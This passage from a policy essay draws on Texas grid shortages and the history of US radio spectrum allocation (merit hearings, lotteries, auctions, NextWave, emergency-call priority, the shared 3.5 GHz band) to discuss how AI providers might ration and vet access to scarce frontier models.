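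Many businesses can also send their requests to a second AI provider within minutes, whereas Texas homes couldn't connect to another grid in February 2021. Switching relieves a shortage in the same way that imports helped ERCOT's neighbours. It also splits a customer's records between two companies, so each is less likely to recognise an attack spread over many requests.

The biggest difference between electricity and AI compute is in public oversight. The Texas regulator could set prices by order, and federal investigators sent more than 400 requests for data, which let them reconstruct the night almost minute by minute. Regulation let the public find out what went wrong, though it didn't prevent the disaster. Federal reports had urged power stations to prepare for cold weather since 2011, but 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan. AI companies aren't regulated utilities,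 and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a provider had followed its own order for cutting customers off. Contracts could supply some of that oversight. If a provider owed compensation to every customer it cut off out of turn, it would have to keep records that those customers could check.

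## Radio spectrum: hearings, lotteries, auctions and priority for emergency services

The US government has much more power over radio than over AI companies, because federal law has treated the airwaves as a public resource since 1927. Over the past century it has chosen radio users on merit, by lottery and by price.

The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies, from 3 kilohertz to 300 gigahertz, that can carry communications. Signals interfere when they overlap in frequency, place and time. Switching off a signal frees its frequency at once, but nobody can save an unused hour of spectrum for later, just as nobody can save an idle hour on a chip.

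### What a band is for, and who uses it

Regulators decide what each block of frequencies is for, such as television or mobile phones, which is called allocation. They also decide which company or agency may use each part of the block, which is called assignment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes both decisions for everyone except federal agencies. An AI company makes similar decisions when it divides its chips between research and customers, then chooses among the customers.

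In the early 1920s the US Commerce Secretary licensed every applicant and restricted only the frequency, location and hours of each station. A court found in April 1926 that he had no legal power to impose those limits, and chaos followed, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which required regulators to license stations according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

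### Hearings judged on merit

When several applicants wanted the same licence, regulators held a comparative hearing, where each argued that it would serve the public best. A hearing can separate competent applicants from incompetent ones, but it works badly when many are competent. Applicants for the first mobile phone licences submitted large engineering and market studies, and people told stories of markets decided by a single extra cell site. One participant recalled in RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses* that the hearings "turned on very obscure points". Appeals delayed the outcome in some markets well into the 1990s.

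Hearings also encourage waste. Kwerel and Strack, who both worked for the FCC, pointed out in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) that applicants improve their chances by spending more on lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, and that most of that spending does nothing for the public. The winner then receives a valuable licence without paying for the licence itself.

### Coase's case for selling rights

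The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell rights to frequencies and let owners trade them. He wrote that it was "not clear why we should have to rely on the Federal Communications Commission" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023). Police, taxi firms, oil companies and film studios all wanted frequencies, and he thought prices were especially helpful when uses varied so much.

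Coase thought radio frequencies could be treated like other resources, despite interference. Regulators prevent interference by restricting who may transmit, but owners with clear rights can also prevent it by bargaining. Suppose a frequency would earn a taxi firm $30,000 a year and an oil company $50,000. If the taxi firm holds the licence, the oil company can buy it for $40,000 a year and both are better off. The oil company ends up with the frequency whichever firm first holds the licence, and the regulator never has to find out what it is worth to either.

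This depends on bargaining being cheap. If the legal fees for the deal are $25,000, they exceed the $20,000 gain, and the taxi firm keeps the frequency. An auction avoids the problem by giving the licence to the highest bidder from the start.

Bargaining costs are also one of the main objections to selling all spectrum. Bazelon and colleagues noted that millions of people with cordless phones and garage-door openers could hardly organise themselves to bid for a frequency. Regulators therefore leave some bands unlicensed, so that anyone with approved equipment can use them. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports this, since he compared the costs of different arrangements and didn't assume that private ownership is always best.

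A second objection to auctions is that bids can leave out a service's value to the public. Advertisers pay for free television, so a station's bid reflects what its programmes are worth to advertisers, not to viewers. The same objection applies to public safety radio, which US law exempts from auctions.

Critics also feared that phone companies would pass the cost of licences on to customers. Kwerel and Strack answered that a company charges as much as customers will pay, regardless of what its licence cost. Mobile operators that had received free licences charged no less than operators in the same market that had bought theirs. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that auctions had little or no harmful effect on customers' prices. By the same logic, giving an AI company cheap chips wouldn't lower its token prices while capacity was short.

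Few people in Washington took Coase seriously. When he presented his ideas, the FCC's first question was whether it was all "a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Hazlett, Porter and Smith recount in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Coase* that policy experts mocked the proposal and the industry opposed it. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* lists regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters among the causes of the long delay in adopting it.

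### The cellular lotteries

In 1982, Congress let the FCC award licences by lottery, rather than by hearing or auction, among applicants who met minimum requirements. The FCC soon used lotteries for mobile phone licences. Winners could resell their licences, so people with no intention of running a phone network applied. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, and some winners made tens of millions of dollars.

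Simple arithmetic explains the flood. If a licence is worth V and an application costs c, each of N applicants can expect to win V/N. People keep applying until that equals the cost:

N = V/c

If a licence worth $10 million is awarded by lottery and each application costs $1,000, up to 10,000 people will apply, together spending as much as $10 million on paperwork. Cutting the application cost to $200 raises the limit to 50,000 applicants and leaves the total unchanged. In theory, the lottery wastes as much money as the licence is worth, though in practice fewer people may apply, or applicants may misjudge their chances.

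### Auctions from 1994

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first on July 25, 1994, selling ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. By early 2001 the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion.

Licences are often worth more together than apart. A phone company might value licences for New York and Boston at $10 million each but at $30 million as a pair. If the FCC sold New York first, the company would have to decide how high to bid without knowing whether it would get Boston. The FCC instead kept bidding open on every licence in a sale until nobody raised a bid on any of them, so bidders could watch all the prices and change their plans. They could still end up with only one licence of a pair, but the risk was smaller.

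By the FCC's count, awarding a licence took an average of 720 days by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The agency gave these figures while defending its auctions, and they exclude delays after the award, which were the worst ones for some licences.

### Reserved places and NextWave

Congress worried that large companies would buy all the licences, so it told the FCC to give small firms a chance. For a group of mobile licences called the C block, the FCC admitted only bidders with less than $125 million in annual revenue and less than $500 million in assets. It took 25% off small firms' winning bids. Winners could also pay over ten years at low interest, without repaying any principal for the first six.

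These terms encouraged firms to bid too much. Say a licence has an even chance of turning out to be worth $200 million or $40 million. A buyer who pays in cash should offer at most the average, $120 million. A buyer who puts down 10% and can abandon the rest breaks even at a much higher bid, *b*:

0.5 × (200 − *b*) = 0.5 × 0.1*b*, so *b* ≈ $182 million

If the licence turns out to be worth $40 million, this buyer defaults and loses only the deposit. The FCC's rules made defaulters liable for a penalty and any shortfall when the agency resold the licence, but a bankrupt firm may be unable to pay.

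C block winners bid $1.35 per resident for each megahertz, compared with $0.51 in an earlier sale open to large companies. The easy loans explain some of the difference, since a dollar due in ten years costs less than a dollar today. But many winners couldn't pay even on those terms, and licences covering a third of the block's potential service went back to the FCC.

The most prominent case was NextWave Personal Communications, which won 63 licences in 1996 with bids of $4.74 billion, according to a Justice Department brief, then stopped paying and went into bankruptcy. The FCC cancelled the licences and sold them to Verizon Wireless and others for nearly $16 billion, but an appeals court annulled the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Arguments in NextWave Licensing Case*. In January 2003 the Supreme Court sided with NextWave by eight votes to one. It ruled that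 bankruptcy law bars the FCC from revoking a bankrupt company's licences because it missed payments for them, UPI (2003) reported.

In some places these frequencies sat idle for almost a decade. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick, 2005) cites estimates that consumers lost close to $40 billion, nearly four times what bidders had offered for the whole C block. NextWave's bids looked reckless in the late 1990s, but by 2001 other companies were willing to pay more than three times as much for the same frequencies.

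The FCC later stopped lending to winners and split the licences into smaller pieces. By late 2004, no small winner from the 1999 resale had failed to meet its obligations. Ending the loans probably helped prevent defaults, but it didn't keep small firms in the business. They had already passed more than 40% of that sale's potential service to larger companies. Some may never have been very independent, since outside investors could hold up to 85% of a qualifying firm.

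The FCC told Congress in 1997 that 484 of 608 auction winners (80%) were small businesses or other favoured bidders, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. Musick's figures are a much better test of the policy because they show who held the licences years later, while the FCC counted firms on the day they won.

### Priority for emergency calls

After a disaster, so many people use their phones that rescuers may be unable to get through. CISA, the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, runs Wireless Priority Service, which moves certain callers ahead of the public when they dial *272 before a number. Phone companies take part voluntarily. CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* reports a 95% success rate for these calls.

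Eligibility depends on a person's job. According to CISA's *Priority Services Eligibility* (2023), a CISA centre decides who qualifies and places each user in one of five categories, from senior officials to disaster recovery workers. Phone companies use the categories only in severe congestion. Each organisation has a contact person who enrols its staff, and a phone company can't add the service at a customer's request, according to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). CISA therefore relies on employers to know what each person's job is.

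Eligible organisations span 16 sectors and include banks, farms and commercial buildings. CISA encourages executives and media staff to enrol. Priority loses its value if too many people have it. If 600 people are trying to call through a tower that can connect 60 of them, each has a 10% chance. With 30 priority users, all 30 get through and the other 570 people each have about a 5% chance. With 300 priority users, each has a 20% chance and nobody else gets through.

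Even with priority, a caller has to wait for a free channel when all of them are busy. Preemption frees a channel by removing another user. Urgent Communications' *Verizon preemption service ‘available’ to public-safety customers but not necessarily ‘enabled’* describes this difference. CISA says its priority calls don't cut off calls in progress, but Das (2022) reported that new FCC rules explicitly authorise the service to preempt public traffic. Both statements can be true because the rules permit preemption without requiring it.

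FirstNet, a national network for emergency services that AT&T operates, uses preemption. Its primary users are police, firefighters, ambulance crews, emergency managers and 911 staff. If a cell is full, the network moves or disconnects ordinary customers to make room for them, sparing only 911 calls, according to the FirstNet Authority's *Five Top Things to Know About FirstNet Central*. No one has to approve this at the time. Bratcher's *Experience FirstNet* describes priority as "automatic and always on".

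According to the FirstNet Authority, utilities, hospitals, schools and public works departments are "extended primary" users, with lower priority. They can be raised temporarily to the top level during an incident, so a repair crew can have strong priority on the day it restores a power line without having it all year. People who sign up individually must submit documents about their work, and FirstNet verifies the account before they can use it.

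### The shared band at 3.5 GHz

In the 1990s the FCC mostly gave each licensee exclusive use of its frequencies. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service, which it created in 2015, instead lets three groups share the band from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz:

- Incumbents, mainly Navy radars and some satellite ground stations, have protection from everyone else.
- Priority licensees have bought ten-year rights to 10-megahertz channels, with at most seven channels sold per county. The FCC raised about $4.6 billion from these licences in 2020.
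- Open users pay nothing for a licence and use whatever the other two groups leave free.

Private companies approved by the FCC run the databases that coordinate them. A base station gets access in four steps:

1. It registers its location, antenna height, equipment identity and operator.
2. The database calculates what would interfere with higher-ranking users, then grants a channel and a maximum power.
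3. The station keeps checking in. If it loses contact, it must stop transmitting.
4. Sensors along the coast listen for Navy radar. When they detect it, the database moves nearby stations to another channel or shuts them off within minutes.

Priority licences cover only the lower 100 megahertz, which holds ten channels, and a licence doesn't guarantee a particular channel. If radar takes two channels in a county where all seven licences have been sold, the database can fit the licensees into the remaining eight. Open users then have one channel there plus the upper 50 megahertz. If radar takes five, two of the seven licences have no channel, and open users have only the upper 50 megahertz.

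A station can't legally transmit unless it registers in the database, so access depends on being visible. But phones and laptops connect through a registered base station without registering themselves, so the database identifies the operator but doesn't record who uses its network or what they say. The rules also give the Navy some secrecy by forbidding sensor operators to store or disclose the movements of its ships.

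Open users have the weakest claim to the 3.5 GHz band. In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's power to hold auctions, which had lapsed in March 2023, and ordered it to auction at least 800 megahertz. The law didn't exempt the 3.5 GHz band, and AT&T had already proposed moving the shared service elsewhere so that the FCC could sell it for exclusive use. A company that had built a factory network on free access would have no licence to defend or sell if that happened.

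### Lessons for access to AI models

Vetting security professionals resembles a merit hearing. The cellular cases suggest that providers should set a standard and admit everyone who meets it, because ranking qualified applicants against each other leads to arbitrary choices and expensive applications. Anthropic's published requirements largely follow this approach. The government's lists of approved customers in June had no published criteria. They were worse than FCC hearings in one respect, because losing applicants at the FCC knew the standard and could appeal.

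A lottery for scarce model access would be fair only if nobody could enter twice or resell their access. The networks of fake accounts that copied Claude show how hard it is to enforce either rule. If opening an account cost a few dollars, speculators would file thousands of entries, as they did for cellular licences.

Auctions resemble pricing, which shuts out those who can't afford the price. To avoid repeating NextWave's failure, a government or provider that wants small labs to have frontier access should give them use of the model rather than a long-term claim on capacity that they have to finance. Credits that expire each month and can't be transferred would do this. If a startup failed, the chips set aside for it would sit idle for weeks at most, and a larger rival couldn't buy up its share.

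FirstNet's temporary priority increases would also work for AI. A provider could raise a hospital's priority during a cyberattack and lower it afterwards, which would keep the permanent priority list short. Providers would gain little from copying FirstNet's right to disconnect other customers, because most model requests finish within seconds or minutes, and stopping an agent partway through a long job can waste the computing already done.

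The shared band's database is the closest match to monitoring as a condition of use. Anthropic's original rule for Fable was similar, since a customer that refused to let the company keep records couldn't use the model. But the database needs very little information, because engineers can predict interference from a station's position, frequency and power. The equivalent facts about an AI customer, such as its identity, model and token count, would reveal an unusually heavy user but not what the user was doing. A provider needs to see what people ask, which raises confidentiality objections that radio engineers never faced.

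Evasion is also harder to detect with AI models than with radio. Inspectors with the right antennas can trace an illegal transmitter by its signal, but a downloaded model running on private chips sends out nothing they could trace from the street.

The FCC can attach conditions to a licence because the spectrum is public, but AI companies own or rent their chips. A government that wants to decide who uses those chips needs a law that lets it do so, or has to rely on informal pressure, as one apparently did with OpenAI in June.

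The slow pace of spectrum policy may be the hardest part to adapt to AI. Mobile licences last ten years and usually renew, so a 233-day award process is short by comparison. But Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in 153 days. Because open-weight models are only months behind, a review as slow as an FCC auction could finish after attackers had a model just as good. Reviewers should therefore approve customers once for a whole class of models, then check them again when their conduct or the models' abilities change.
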